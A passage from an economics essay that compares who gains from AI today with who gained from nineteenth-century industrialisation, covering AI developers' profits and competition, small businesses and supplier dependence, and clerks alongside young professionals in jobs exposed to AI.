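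The other winners, in their view, will be firms that manage to reorganise their work around AI. A tax authority could use a model to look for fraud, but it would still have to justify every adverse decision legally and deal with appeals, so a slightly better model would help it only a little. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) similarly assumes that firms have to invest in new procedures and skills before they get the full benefit of AI. Its preliminary estimates are consistent with too little investment of this kind so far.

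It is less clear that these firms will keep the gains. Greg's mill was good at using new spinning machines, but so were its competitors. A firm that reorganises well can earn extra profits only until other firms learn to do the same. One of Garicano and Saa-Requejo's examples suggests this could take a long time. The United States began spending $27 billion on digital hospital records in 2009, and more than a decade later physicians spent about half their day filling them in.

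### What could make a lead last

Korinek and Vipra (2024) explain in *Concentrating Intelligence* how strong competition among developers could still end in monopoly. In several digital markets, many companies entered early and accepted years of losses because each hoped to be among the survivors. AI has similar economies of scale, and the same model can edit text, plan holidays and check computer code. Fewer developers can survive if the fixed cost of a frontier model grows faster than the market.

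There was little sign of monopoly when they wrote. Fourteen companies had produced models better than the original GPT-4, and OpenAI had cut its price for a given amount of output by 92 percent in less than 18 months. Many observers thought prices barely covered running costs. Low prices are good for customers, but this competition resembles the price war between two equal developers, which can end when one of them runs out of money.

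A developer might also pull ahead by learning from its users. Google beat Microsoft in search partly because more searches led to better results, which attracted more searches. Garicano and Saa-Requejo doubt that this will work as well for AI, because contracts with business customers usually forbid developers to train on their data. Korinek and Vipra don't consider such data the main source of better models. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that if each addition of data soon helps less than the one before, learning from users can help the companies that are behind.

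The more serious possibility is that AI helps to improve AI. Korinek and Vipra point out that a developer with a better model for its own use can build the next one faster, and may then keep extending its lead. Garicano and Saa-Requejo accept that something like this could happen, and consider programming a likely area for developers to gain from learning.

Nineteenth-century engineers also used machines to make better machines, but they usually sold them to others, who could then study them. An AI developer can keep its best model to itself. The closest precedent may be Henry Bessemer's process for making gilt powder, which was used for decoration. Bessemer chose not to patent the process because he would have had to describe the machines to competitors. Clark explains that Bessemer ordered the parts from different firms and assembled them with his brothers-in-law behind a double set of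 doors. His powder cost about 5 percent as much to make as the competing German powder, and he earned enormous profits for years.

A secret is less valuable if competitors can reach the same result another way. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to match a given model has been falling about sixfold a year, so a developer has to keep making discoveries to stay ahead. If several developers use AI to improve their models at a similar pace, customers may get most of the benefit. Bontadini and colleagues describe such a process, in which AI makes it cheaper to produce more AI and the price to users falls.

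The price a leading AI developer can charge also depends heavily on how far behind the open-weight models are. A reader who had co-written a proposal for a European public AI laboratory replied to Garicano and Saa-Requejo that Chinese open models seemed to be falling further behind. The reader cited a US government evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and suspected that Chinese developers' own test results had hidden the growing gap. In the accounting firm example, if the rival model saves the firm only $30 instead of $60, the leader can charge $80 instead of $50.

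### Profits so far

*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026) finds that chip companies have already earned substantial revenue from AI, while the path to profit for models and applications is still uncertain. The companies' results fit that description. The figures below for Nvidia, TSMC, Amazon and Palantir come from their annual results, those for OpenAI come from the news site The Information, and those for Anthropic are a forecast it gave investors in May 2026.

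| Layer | Company and period | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, year to January 2026 | $216 billion | $120 billion net profit |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC, 2025 | $122 billion | $55 billion net profit |
| Cloud computing | Amazon Web Services, 2025 | $129 billion | $46 billion operating profit |
| Models | OpenAI, first half of 2025 | $4.3 billion | $7.8 billion operating loss |
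| Models | Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $10.9 billion | $0.6 billion operating profit |
| Applications | Palantir, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $1.6 billion net profit |

The difference in profit between chips and models is too large for accounting to explain, although the figures cover different periods and TSMC, Amazon and Palantir also earn money that has little to do with AI models. Nvidia kept about 56 cents of every dollar of revenue as net profit, while Anthropic expected to keep about 5 cents as operating profit and, according to Garicano and Saa-Requejo, to return to losses later in the year.

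Cloud companies profit less from AI than Amazon's figure suggests. The Information reported that in the three months to August 2025, Oracle kept about 14 cents of each dollar it took in from renting out servers with Nvidia chips, before paying its general expenses. A company that rents out the same chips as its competitors has trouble charging more than they do.

Application companies vary just as much. Palantir fits its software closely to the data and procedures of governments and large companies, so the software is hard to replace. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, passed $1 billion in annualised revenue in November 2025, but it was buying models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sold their own programming tools.

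A developer that is losing money may still sell its existing models at a profit and spend everything it earns on the next one. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think developers can't avoid this, and compare them with EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s and needed a rescue by 1980. They think EMI had spent all its scanner revenue on trying to stay ahead. Teece instead blamed EMI's lack of the sales, training and repair network that hospitals needed and General Electric had. If Teece is right, a developer needs strong customer relationships as much as a better model.

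### What a monopoly would take from everyone else

If competition among developers ended, users and workers could lose more than the monopolist gained. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, study a country that imports AI from a single foreign supplier. They suggest their analysis is also a useful approximation when a domestic supplier's profits don't circulate widely in the economy.

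In the main model, firms in one sector can use AI to replace all their unskilled workers, who then compete for jobs in the rest of the economy and push down wages there. The AI supplier can charge a usage fee for each unit of AI and an access fee that every firm has to pay, like an annual subscription. The usage fee makes each product more expensive. The access fee makes it harder for firms to cover their fixed costs, so there are fewer firms and customers have less variety.

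The supplier can't raise its fees without limit, because firms could go back to employing people. As the displaced workers' wages fall, switching back becomes cheaper, which lowers the most the supplier can charge. At that maximum, adopting AI leaves firms almost no better off, like the accounting firm that pays $99 for a tool that saves it $100.

Athey and Scott Morton express the change in a country's welfare as the product of three effects:

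W₁/W₀ = (c₀/c₁)^α × (F/(F + φ))^(α/(σ − 1)) × (Y₁/Y₀)^(1 + α/(σ − 1))

W is welfare, c is the cost of producing one unit in the sector that can use AI, and Y is national income, with 0 for the economy without AI and 1 for the economy with it. The access fee is φ, and a firm's other fixed costs are F. The sector's share of spending is α, and σ measures how readily customers switch between its products.

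Suppose half of all spending goes to this sector (α = 0.5) and σ = 3. If AI lowers unit costs by 30 percent even after the usage fee, the first effect raises welfare by about 20 percent. If the access fee is as large as a firm's other fixed costs, the second effect multiplies welfare by 0.84, which cancels almost the whole gain. If national income also fell by 2 percent because the fees go abroad, the country would be about 2 percent worse off than it was without AI.

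Displaced workers can suffer what Athey and Scott Morton call a "double harm". Their wages fall when firms adopt AI, and if the price of AI later rises, the things they buy become more expensive. A small price increase doesn't bring back any jobs, because firms in their model either adopt AI fully or don't use it. In simpler models, a higher price for machines helps these workers because firms hire some of them back.

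The size of these losses depends on the numbers chosen, and the model has only one supplier, while today's market has more than one. Still, the model shows why the number of developers matters to people who never buy AI. If several good developers competed, their fees would be closer to the cost of providing the service.

### Closer to machine makers than to bankers

On the evidence so far, AI developers resemble machine makers more than the haute bourgeoisie. They have earned much less than their chip suppliers, whereas we would expect firms at the top to earn the most. Like Boulton and Watt, they charge for use and leave much of the benefit to customers who have alternatives. Their lead has no fixed expiry date, so it could end sooner than a patent would, or last longer if AI speeds up their own research and competitors can't keep up.

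Chip suppliers are the hardest of today's firms to match by function with a nineteenth-century group. No group of machine makers in the historical evidence had a position as strong as Nvidia's and TSMC's, and the coal and iron owners are only a loose comparison. Large firms that use AI are also an imperfect match for the cotton masters who grew rich. Arkwright became rich by running mills early and on a large scale, but later cotton masters such as Greg earned ordinary returns while cloth became cheaper. Large firms that use AI may therefore have a few years of high profits before competition passes most of the gain on to their customers.

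## Small businesses and the firms that adopt AI

If competition passes most of a new technology's gains on to customers, firms that adopt it late may gain nothing and have to sell at lower prices. Marx and Engels expected small owners to sink into the working class in much this way, and Engels still believed it in the 1890s. *Small Business and Social Mobility in France* quotes his claim that large-scale production would eliminate small owners as surely as "a train runs over a pushcart". Almost a century later, 16 percent of the French workforce still worked independently.

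Eduard Bernstein, a German socialist who had worked closely with Engels, decided that the prediction was wrong. In *The Preconditions of Socialism* (1899), he compared German occupational counts from 1882 and 1895. The number of people working in industrial firms with up to five workers had risen by about 24 percent, while the population had grown by 13.5 percent. Bernstein acknowledged that large firms had grown faster still, but they had not wiped out the small ones. Karl Kautsky, the leading theorist of Bernstein's party, replied that many of the survivors were independent in name only. Both could be right, since a small firm can stay in business after its owner loses control of it.

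### Counting Victorian owners

Britain had no count of its businesses that could settle the argument. Historians have since made one, the British Business Census of Entrepreneurs, from the population censuses. *Changes in Victorian entrepreneurship in England and Wales 1851-1911* (Bennett, Smith and colleagues, 2021) explains how.

From 1891, householders had to state on the census whether each person employed others, worked for an employer or worked on their own account, meaning they ran a business without employees. Before that, officials told only employers to identify themselves and give the size of their workforce. In 1881, for example, Robert Shaw of Colne in Lancashire described himself as a magistrate and cotton spinner with about 1,200 workers. A grocer who ran a shop alone usually gave no more detail than a grocer's assistant would.

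This is the main gap in the data, so most of the own-account owners counted before 1891 are estimated. For each of 844 occupations, the researchers used the 1891 answers to work out which kinds of people tended to own a business, then looked for people with the same characteristics in the earlier returns. In the market town of Devizes in 1881, the answers alone identify 72 owners. The estimate is 498, compared with 417 in a local trade directory that left out many of the town's businesswomen.

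Officials complained that people answering the 1891 census had a "foolish but very common desire" to exaggerate their position. In *The Population of Non-corporate Business Proprietors in England and Wales 1891–1911*, Bennett, Smith and Montebruno (2020) moved 132,000 people from the employer group to the own-account group to correct for errors of this kind.

The table shows business owners as a percentage of the working population of England and Wales.

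| Year | Employers | Own account | All owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1851 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 15.2 |
| 1861 | 5.5 | 8.6 | 14.1 |
| 1881 | 4.9 | 8.7 | 13.5 |
| 1891 | 4.9 | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| 1901 | 4.3 | 8.9 | 13.2 |
| 1911 | 4.7 | 7.2 | 11.8 |

Own-account businesses were the most common kind throughout. The number of owners rose from about 1.09 million in 1851 to 1.49 million in 1881. Their share of the working population fell, though only slowly, because factories, mines and railways were hiring even faster. Bernstein was therefore right about the number of owners in the nineteenth century.

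The change came after 1901. The number of own-account owners fell by 8 percent between 1901 and 1911 and by another 12 percent over the next decade, while employers' share of the working population rose slightly before the First World War. Between 1901 and 1911, the number of female owners fell by 11 percent, while the number of male owners rose by 6 percent. In the worst-hit trades, about half the women's losses were among those who made what they sold, such as dressmakers.

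Bennett and colleagues point to competition from specialised factories and chains of shops. Bennett, Smith and Montebruno add that rising wages made working for somebody else more attractive. A dressmaker who closed because a factory undersold her lost her living, but she may have been better off if she closed because an employer offered her more. Historians can't use the census to distinguish between these cases, because British officials never asked businesses about their capital or profits.

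### How small shops survived Félix Potin

Artisans came under pressure before shopkeepers did. Crossick dates the worst of it for artisans to the middle third of the nineteenth century, which was mostly a period of growth for independent shops. Shopkeepers' difficulties increased later, when railways had exposed them to distant competitors and department stores were taking their customers.

The department stores started small. Aristide Boucicault, a former pedlar, bought a share in the Bon Marché in 1852, when it had four departments, and according to Tes' *Cornering the market* he was its sole owner eleven years later. These stores accepted a small profit on each item to sell a great many. A store that makes 5 centimes on each of 10,000 packets earns 500 francs, while a shop that makes 20 centimes on each of 500 packets earns 100.

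Félix Potin brought the method to groceries. *The Grocery Trade in Nineteenth-Century Paris* (Faure, 1984) describes how he bought directly from importers and sugar producers, manufactured his own goods and sold a few essentials very cheaply to attract customers. By 1910, forty large firms employed more than a third of the grocery assistants in Paris.

Potin's small competitors fared very differently depending on where they were. The ten central districts of Paris lost 573 grocers' shops, a third of their total, over about fifty years, but the outer, working-class districts gained 955 in the first thirty of those years. Customers there spent too little and too irregularly to interest Potin, who sold fixed packets for cash. They bought on credit and in tiny amounts, perhaps half a pound of sugar and 60 grams of coffee.

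Even in the centre, the smallest shops did surprisingly well. In the third arrondissement, a short walk from the big stores, the number of tiny retailers held steady between 1895 and 1905, while 53 ordinary grocers disappeared. The established grocers, in size between the tiny shops and the big stores, lost the most. They had been the elite of the trade, and Potin wanted their customers.

In England, too, independent shops survived alongside department stores. Stobart (2017), in *Cathedrals of Consumption*, identifies more than 500 English department stores by the 1930s, but finds that their customers also shopped at chains and independent shops. The economist Alfred Marshall wrote in 1896 that the small shopkeeper was "losing ground daily", but fifty years later *The Shops of Britain* still opened with a chapter on how many shops there were.

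Large-scale industry also created work for small firms. Factory-made boots needed mending, and growing towns needed builders and bakers. For reasons like these, Crossick and Haupt's *The Petite Bourgeoisie in Europe 1780-1914* treats small enterprise as central to industrial change. The estimates for England and Wales are consistent with this view. Between 1851 and 1881, the number of owners rose by 64 percent in food sales and 38 percent in construction, but by only 27 percent in manufacturing.

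### Credit, brands and orders from larger firms

Kautsky's objection applies to many of the shops that survived. Parisian grocers bought most of their goods on credit from wholesalers, who largely controlled prices. A few of the larger grocers borrowed from wine merchants and had to buy their supplies from the lender in return. But the wholesalers had a reason to be lenient. Potin and the other large stores bought elsewhere, so the wholesalers could reach customers only through small shops.

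Manufacturers became harder for grocers to deal with as they began to advertise. Grocers had once bought unbranded coffee and chocolate loose, and often roasted or prepared it in the shop. By the end of the century, customers were asking for brands by name. Faure reports that grocers had to stock the best-known brands at very little profit or lose the customer, and that some manufacturers were looking for outlets of their own.

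Suppliers went further in the drink trade, where English brewers increasingly took control of pubs and put in managers to run them. Between 1851 and 1911, the share of people in the refreshment trades who worked on their own account fell from 48 to 24 percent. Brewers weren't the only cause, but publicans had to worry about their suppliers as well as competing pubs.

Artisans more often became dependent through orders. Suppose a cabinetmaker sells 20 tables a month at 50 francs each and spends 30 francs on materials for each, which leaves 400 francs. A department store then takes over the retail trade and offers to buy all 20 tables at 40 francs. The workshop still makes 20 tables and a census would count it the same way, but its owner now earns 200 francs. Writers around 1900 had such arrangements in mind when they dismissed the rising number of small workshops as poor comfort.

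### Staying open without making a profit

Family labour let small businesses survive on incomes that would have ruined a larger firm. Suppose a couple's shop leaves them 2,400 francs a year after stock and rent, and each of them could earn 1,500 francs in a job. The shop can stay open for years because they do not have to pay anyone a wage, but the couple are 600 francs worse off than they would be as employees. They may still prefer to keep the shop because they work for themselves and hope to sell it for more than they paid.

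After 1900 about one Parisian grocery business in five changed hands every year, and a successful grocer usually moved through a series of shops, selling each at a profit. Family and friends provided much of the starting capital, often from the sale or mortgage of land in the countryside. Other grocers went bankrupt. In 613 of the 983 bankruptcies from 1880 to 1895 that Faure studied, too little was left to be worth dividing among the creditors.

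*Business entry and exit*, by Bennett, Montebruno and colleagues, tracks individual English and Welsh business owners from one census to the next between 1851 and 1881, and finds that people often worked for themselves only briefly. The number of small businesses can therefore stay steady while many owners give up and others replace them.

The number of businesses is also a poor guide to who produced most of the output. Limited companies were about 2 percent of the businesses in England and Wales in 1911. Yet Bennett, Smith and Montebruno cite estimates that companies were by then moving towards producing most of the country's output. Small owners remained numerous in the census even as their share of the economy shrank.

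### Which firms use AI

Large firms have been quicker to adopt AI. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found in its 2025 survey that 55 percent of firms with at least 250 workers used some form of it, compared with 30 percent of medium-sized firms and 17 percent of those with 10 to 49 workers. A year earlier the figures were 41, 21 and 11 percent. Use grew proportionally faster among small firms, but the gap between large and small firms widened from 30 to 38 percentage points.

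The survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten workers, much as the early Victorian censuses mostly missed people who worked alone. It also counts a firm that uses AI to translate its emails the same as one that has rebuilt its whole customer service around AI. Adoption rates can't show who profits from AI because they only measure whether firms have started using it.

Better evidence on profits predates the current generation of AI. The economist Tania Babina and colleagues (2024) used employees' CVs and job advertisements to identify US firms that were hiring people with AI skills in the 2010s. Firms that hired more of them grew faster in sales, employment and market value. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, Marciniak (2026) stresses that these gains went mostly to firms that were already large, and that industries with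 more AI investment became more concentrated.

This advantage has probably weakened. In the 2010s a firm that wanted AI usually needed its own specialists and a lot of its own data, whereas a dentist can now subscribe to a general-purpose model for a small fee. But the same model may be worth more to a large bank, which can spread the cost of connecting the model to its records over millions of customers. If the connection costs $1 million and saves $2 per customer a year, a bank with 5 million customers recovers the money in about five weeks, while one with 50,000 customers needs ten years.

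Findings on individual workers are somewhat more encouraging for small firms. Marciniak describes an experiment in which 453 professionals did writing tasks, and ChatGPT cut the time they took by 40 percent while raising the quality of their work. The weaker writers gained most. In a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, AI help raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15 percent, and the less experienced agents improved most. Because these tools help less skilled workers most, they should benefit small firms that can't afford experts.

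The results were less encouraging when Otis and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave small-business owners in Kenya access to an AI adviser through WhatsApp. The adviser made no difference on average. Owners whose businesses had been doing well improved their results by about 15 percent, while those who had been struggling did about 8 percent worse. The struggling owners seem to have asked for help with harder problems. Unlike a customer-support agent, who gets suggestions for a job somebody else has already defined, a shopkeeper has to decide which advice is worth following.

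### Businesses of one

AI can still let a very small firm do things that used to take a much larger one. Maor Shlomo, an Israeli programmer, started Base44 on his own to let people build software by describing it in words. In June 2025, when the company was about six months old and had eight employees, Wix bought it for $80 million. Base44 had made a profit of $189,000 the month before, after paying for the AI models it used.

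Base44 is an extreme case, and we hear about it because it succeeded. Marciniak reports a less encouraging study of freelancers on an online marketplace after the release of ChatGPT and the main image generators. Those in the most exposed occupations lost both work and income, even if they had strong records. Freelancers are the closest modern equivalent to Victorian own-account workers. They could use the new tools as easily as anyone, but they lost work because their clients could use them too.

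A small firm's prospects therefore depend on whether its customers could use AI instead of hiring it. AI may help a plumber write quotes and chase unpaid bills, but customers can't use it to mend a pipe. A freelance translator may work twice as fast with AI and still earn less, because some clients no longer need a translator and the rest expect to pay half as much. The number of one-person businesses could rise in both trades, since AI makes them easier to start and people who lose their jobs need another source of income. Small business would then look healthy on Bernstein's kind of evidence, even if many of those businesses earned very little.

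### When the supplier changes the terms

A firm that builds its product on another company's model depends on its supplier's prices, much like a grocer selling branded chocolate. Suppose a small company sells an AI writing assistant for $20 a month. For each subscription, it pays $8 to the model's developer and spends $7 on everything else, leaving a profit of $5. If the price of the model rises by half, that profit falls to $1 unless customers will pay more.

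Prices for a given level of quality have mostly fallen, but a developer can still charge more for a model's replacement. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in November 2024, it charged four times as much as it had for the previous Haiku model. Customers could keep using the old model for a while, and Anthropic lowered the new price slightly a month later. But developers eventually retire old models, so a company can't rely on keeping the one it prefers.

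A developer can also stop selling its models to a firm that relies on them. In June 2025 Windsurf, which made a programming tool, said that Anthropic had cut off nearly all its direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. The reason was understandable, but Windsurf's customers lost a model that many of them wanted.

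The most serious threat is that the supplier enters the customer's own market. Both Cursor and Windsurf faced this. A developer that sells its own tool doesn't pay anyone else's profit margin on the model. In the writing assistant example, if the model costs the developer $3 to provide, rather than the $8 the small company pays, the developer can sell a similar assistant for $14 and, with the same other costs, still make $4. At that price, the small company would lose $1 on every subscription.

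Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that smaller firms may come to depend on licensing terms that limit their profits. Marciniak reasons from how such markets work rather than from data about small firms' margins. Part of the argument is that a firm that has adapted its records, security procedures and staff training to one company's products can't easily switch to another, even if changing the model itself takes a minute. This poses little risk to a dentist who uses a chatbot to draft letters, but more to a law firm that has reorganised its work around one company's system. Such a law firm is also the kind of firm likely to gain most from AI.

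Open-weight models give deployers some protection, because the developer can't raise the price of a model or withdraw it once a firm has downloaded it. The grocers of Paris had no equivalent, since they had to buy more sugar whenever their supply ran out. A deployer still needs chips or rented computing to run the model, as Marciniak points out, and it may have to accept a weaker model than its competitors use. But being able to switch to an open-weight model can help a firm negotiate better terms with its current developer, even if it never switches.

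Small AI deployers are more exposed than small grocers were in another way. Potin stayed out of working-class districts because people there bought a few grams of coffee on credit, too little to make a shop worth opening. But an AI developer can sell a subscription to one more small customer anywhere at almost no extra selling cost. Small deployers will probably be safest where customers need something a developer doesn't want to provide, such as a visit to the premises or someone who accepts legal responsibility for mistakes.

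## Office workers then and professionals now

The large firms that took customers from small shopkeepers also hired many of the shopkeepers' children. A grocer's son could become a railway clerk, and by 1900 a grocer's daughter could become a typist. Professionals today may have no such stake in the firms that gain from AI, since those firms may be able to grow without hiring them.

### Why large organisations needed clerks

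Katz and Margo (2014), in *Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor*, explain that a small workshop had little need for supervisors, salespeople or careful records, because the apprentice worked beside the master and the customers were local. A factory had to keep track of its workers, materials and income, and find buyers in distant towns.

Railways had even more to record. If a passenger paid ten shillings to travel 100 miles, 30 on one company's line and 70 on another's, a clerk had to credit three shillings to the first company and seven to the second. British railway companies set up a Clearing House in London in 1842 to settle such accounts. Banks entered every deposit and cheque by hand. The British Post Office delivered letters and also ran a savings bank, a money-order service and the telegraph.

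In the United States, clerical and sales workers grew from 1.5 percent of the labour force in 1850 to 9.5 percent in 1910. By 1930 they were about 16 percent of employed civilians.

### How factories lost their middle

Katz and Margo used samples of census records to estimate who worked in American manufacturing. The table shows percentages of the manufacturing workforce.

| Type of worker | 1850 | 1870 | 1900 | 1910 |
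|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-collar | 3.1 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 11.9 |
| Skilled artisans | 39.4 | 31.8 | 28.7 | 22.8 |
| Machine operatives and unskilled | 57.5 | 63.4 | 64.5 | 65.4 |

Artisans were in the middle of the pay scale, and their share fell while the shares above and below them grew, a pattern called "hollowing out". An artisan could make a product from start to finish, whereas a factory operative only had to understand one machine. To make curved needles for sewing machines, for example, a factory used separate machines to cut, point, groove and bend the metal.

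A plant's size seems to have mattered more than whether it used steam power. Between 1850 and 1880, steam-powered plants employed more women and children, which Katz and Margo treat as a sign of less skilled work. But when the two compared plants with similar numbers of workers, that difference disappeared or reversed. Large plants could divide the work into simpler jobs, and they needed more people to manage it.

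The rise in white-collar work after 1900 is less certain than it appears in the table. Before 1910 the census recorded people's occupations but not their industries, so researchers had to infer the industry from the occupation, which works for a shoemaker but not for a clerk. The clerical and sales share of manufacturing rose from 1.6 to 6.3 percent in the decade when the census began to ask about industry, and some of that increase may come from the new question. The artisans' decline was already clear by 1900, before the question was added.

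Outside manufacturing, artisans did much better. They were 11.6 percent of the whole labour force in 1850 and 11.9 percent in 1910, partly because growing cities needed builders. Census shares don't track individuals, so they can't show whether displaced shoemakers became bricklayers. A man of fifty who had made shoes all his life may never have found work that paid as well.

Clerks' pay helps to explain why their number rose. Employers could have paid clerks less if the main cause had been that more people could do the job, but would have had to pay more if they wanted more clerks than they could easily find. Katz and Margo measured pay between 1820 and 1880 from the records of US Army forts, which hired civilian labourers, artisans and clerks. Between the 1820s and the 1870s, a clerk's pay rose from 1.89 to 2.24 times a labourer's, and from slightly less than an artisan's to 15 percent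 more. Demand for clerks therefore grew somewhat faster than supply, at least if the forts were typical employers.

### More graduates and a smaller premium

After 1890 the number of clerks kept growing, but their pay advantage shrank. Goldin and Katz (1995), in *The Decline of Non-Competing Groups*, found that ordinary American office workers earned almost twice as much as production workers in 1890 and about one and a half times as much by the late 1920s.

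The federal population census first asked about income and education in 1940, so Goldin and Katz (1999) had to piece together the earlier history from other sources. *Decreasing (and then Increasing) Inequality in America* describes some of them, including the 1890 census of manufactures, official surveys of wages and hours, and Iowa's 1915 state census. Goldin and Katz measured the wage premium for office work by comparing office workers' pay with production workers' pay, separately for men and women.

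They also checked whether the Great Depression had distorted the later figures. Office workers' monthly pay rose relative to unskilled manual workers' pay in the mid-1930s, but mainly because the manual workers lost more hours. By the late 1930s the ratio had returned to its late-1920s level.

Clerks' real pay could rise even as their premium over production workers shrank. If a production worker's real pay doubles from $10 to $20 a week while the ratio of clerks' pay to production workers' pay falls from 2 to 1.5, a clerk's pay rises from $20 to $30, though the clerk has less reason to feel superior.

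Goldin and Katz attribute most of the change to schooling. Office jobs generally required a high-school diploma. The number of high-school graduates relative to other workers more than doubled between 1890 and 1930, rising by 16 percent in the first two decades, 40 percent in the third and 50 percent in the fourth. The "non-competing groups" of the title are workers who can't move into each other's jobs. Free high schools let many more manual workers' children compete for office jobs. New limits on immigration, which reduced the number of less-educated workers, explain only about an eighth of the relative increase in educated ones.

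Office machines added to the effect of schooling. Before there were adding machines, an employer might pay extra for a bookkeeper who could add long columns of figures quickly and accurately. With a machine, an ordinary graduate could do the same work. Goldin and Katz therefore think the new technology helped employers replace exceptionally able workers with educated workers and machines.

The effect of women's entry into offices is harder to separate from that of schooling, since many of the new graduates were women. Employers paid women less than men, so the average office salary would have fallen as women replaced men even if nobody's pay had changed. But the premium fell by a similar proportion for both men and women, so the shift from men to women can't be the whole explanation. Competition from women may still have held down men's salaries.

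The decline stopped in the 1930s, when manufacturers also began to want more high-school graduates. A group's premium can therefore recover, or at least hold steady, if new employers need its skills.

### Whether clerks lost status

The sociologists C. Wright Mills, David Lockwood and Harry Braverman, writing between 1951 and 1974, thought clerks had lost much more than part of their premium. They argued in different ways that office work had lost skill and status. In the usual account, the Victorian clerk was a trainee manager who knew the owner personally and could hope to become a partner, while later clerks sat in large offices, did one small part of a routine task and had little prospect of promotion.

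*The Process of Occupational Sex-Typing* uses the historian Gregory Anderson's research to argue that this account romanticises the Victorian office. Anderson found that copyists did much of the work. They were temporary staff who were paid a fixed amount for each letter or ledger entry and needed little more than literacy and neat handwriting. Many permanent clerks also had insecure jobs, because firms often failed in financial crises. Some avoided unemployment only by taking marginal jobs, and lived in poverty.

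The word "clerk" has also changed meaning. In the Post Office's staff records, it covered everyone between the copyists and the heads of department. Many of the better-paid clerks would now have titles such as accountant or manager. A comparison of Victorian and modern clerks therefore includes managers only in the Victorian group, which makes clerks seem to have lost more status than they did.

Salaries give little support to the idea of a collapse. Average real pay for office staff at the Great Western Railway more than doubled between 1870 and 1933. In the Post Office's telegraph offices it more than tripled between 1876 and 1931, although pay rose only modestly in some departments. But clerks' sense of rank depended on their distance from manual workers, whose pay was also rising. Clerks could have earned more than their fathers and still been closer to the factory workers they wanted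 to stay above.

Average salaries can also mislead when a machine eliminates the lowest-paid jobs. If an office employs six copyists at £50 a year and four clerks at £150, the average salary is £90. If a machine replaces the copyists, the average rises to £150 although nobody has had a pay rise. The same could happen today if AI does the work of junior staff.

### Machines that needed an operator

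The most important difference between the two periods is that most nineteenth-century office machines still needed a person to do the work. A firm that sends 300 letters a day needs ten copyists if each writes 30. If typewriters let each employee produce 90, and letters become so much cheaper that the firm sends 1,350 a day, it needs 15 typists. But if AI writes the letters and one employee can check 3,000 a day, the firm would have to send 45,000 a day to employ 15 people.

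Some machines did replace office workers directly. A typist with carbon paper could make several copies of a letter at once, so the firm no longer had to pay a copyist to write each one. Copyists may therefore be a better precedent for today's junior professionals than the clerks who went on to run departments.

Computers are a partial precedent for AI. In Katz and Margo's figures, clerical and sales workers fell from 25.9 percent of American employment in 1980 to 23.1 percent in 2010, while professional, technical and managerial workers grew from about 28 to 39 percent. Computers took over routine office tasks but increased the demand for people who could analyse information and make decisions.

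AI threatens that second group too, because it can write code, draft contracts or analyse accounts. Industrialisation created many more office jobs, while schooling reduced the extra pay they offered. If AI does the work itself, however, firms should want fewer people in the affected jobs, and employment, pay or both would fall relative to other work.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

An employer who needs less human labour can dismiss people, pay them less or stop hiring. Dismissals are the easiest to notice, but American payroll records suggest that employers have mostly cut back by hiring fewer young people.

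In *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll software company, to compare workers of different ages in occupations more and less exposed to AI. They ranked occupations' exposure by roughly how much of the work a language model could do or help with.

Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), extends the data to June 2026. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI had fallen about 11 percent since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the other three fifths, it had grown about 10 percent. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept up with the others, a gap that had been 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable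 gap, and there was no sign of widespread job loss.

Employment fell mainly where people used AI to automate tasks, and was stable or rising where they used it more as an aid. Young workers also did worst in jobs that depend on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures. A new accountant may know the tax rules, which an AI model can also learn from text, while an experienced one may also remember that a particular client always forgets to declare something.

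Critics suggested that higher interest rates explained the decline better than AI did, and questioned whether the timing fitted AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that interest rates affect employment in general but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more in exposed jobs. The later data strengthen their case, because the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. The gap also remained when they left out technology firms and allowed for remote work.

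The timing still makes it hard to attribute the fall to AI. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year, so it can't explain a fall that began earlier. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that some of the trends started before people used generative AI widely. They also note that the gap is smaller among people with similar education, and larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. They present their results as an early warning and don't claim to have measured how much of the gap AI caused.

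It is also uncertain which jobs are exposed to AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed nearly 14,000 workers and found that exposure scores explained only about half the variation in AI use between occupations. *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the example of medical secretaries. Their score predicted that 61 percent would use AI, but only about 17 percent did, because of privacy rules and the consequences of errors.

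### Why unemployment has not risen

Before the payroll study *Canaries in the Coal Mine* first appeared, many commentators thought the evidence suggested that AI was not taking young people's jobs. Thompson recalls in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People* that John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* had seen entry-level technology hiring recover, and that the economics writer Noah Smith had found little sign of AI taking graduates' jobs. Thompson had considered the debate settled until the study reopened it.

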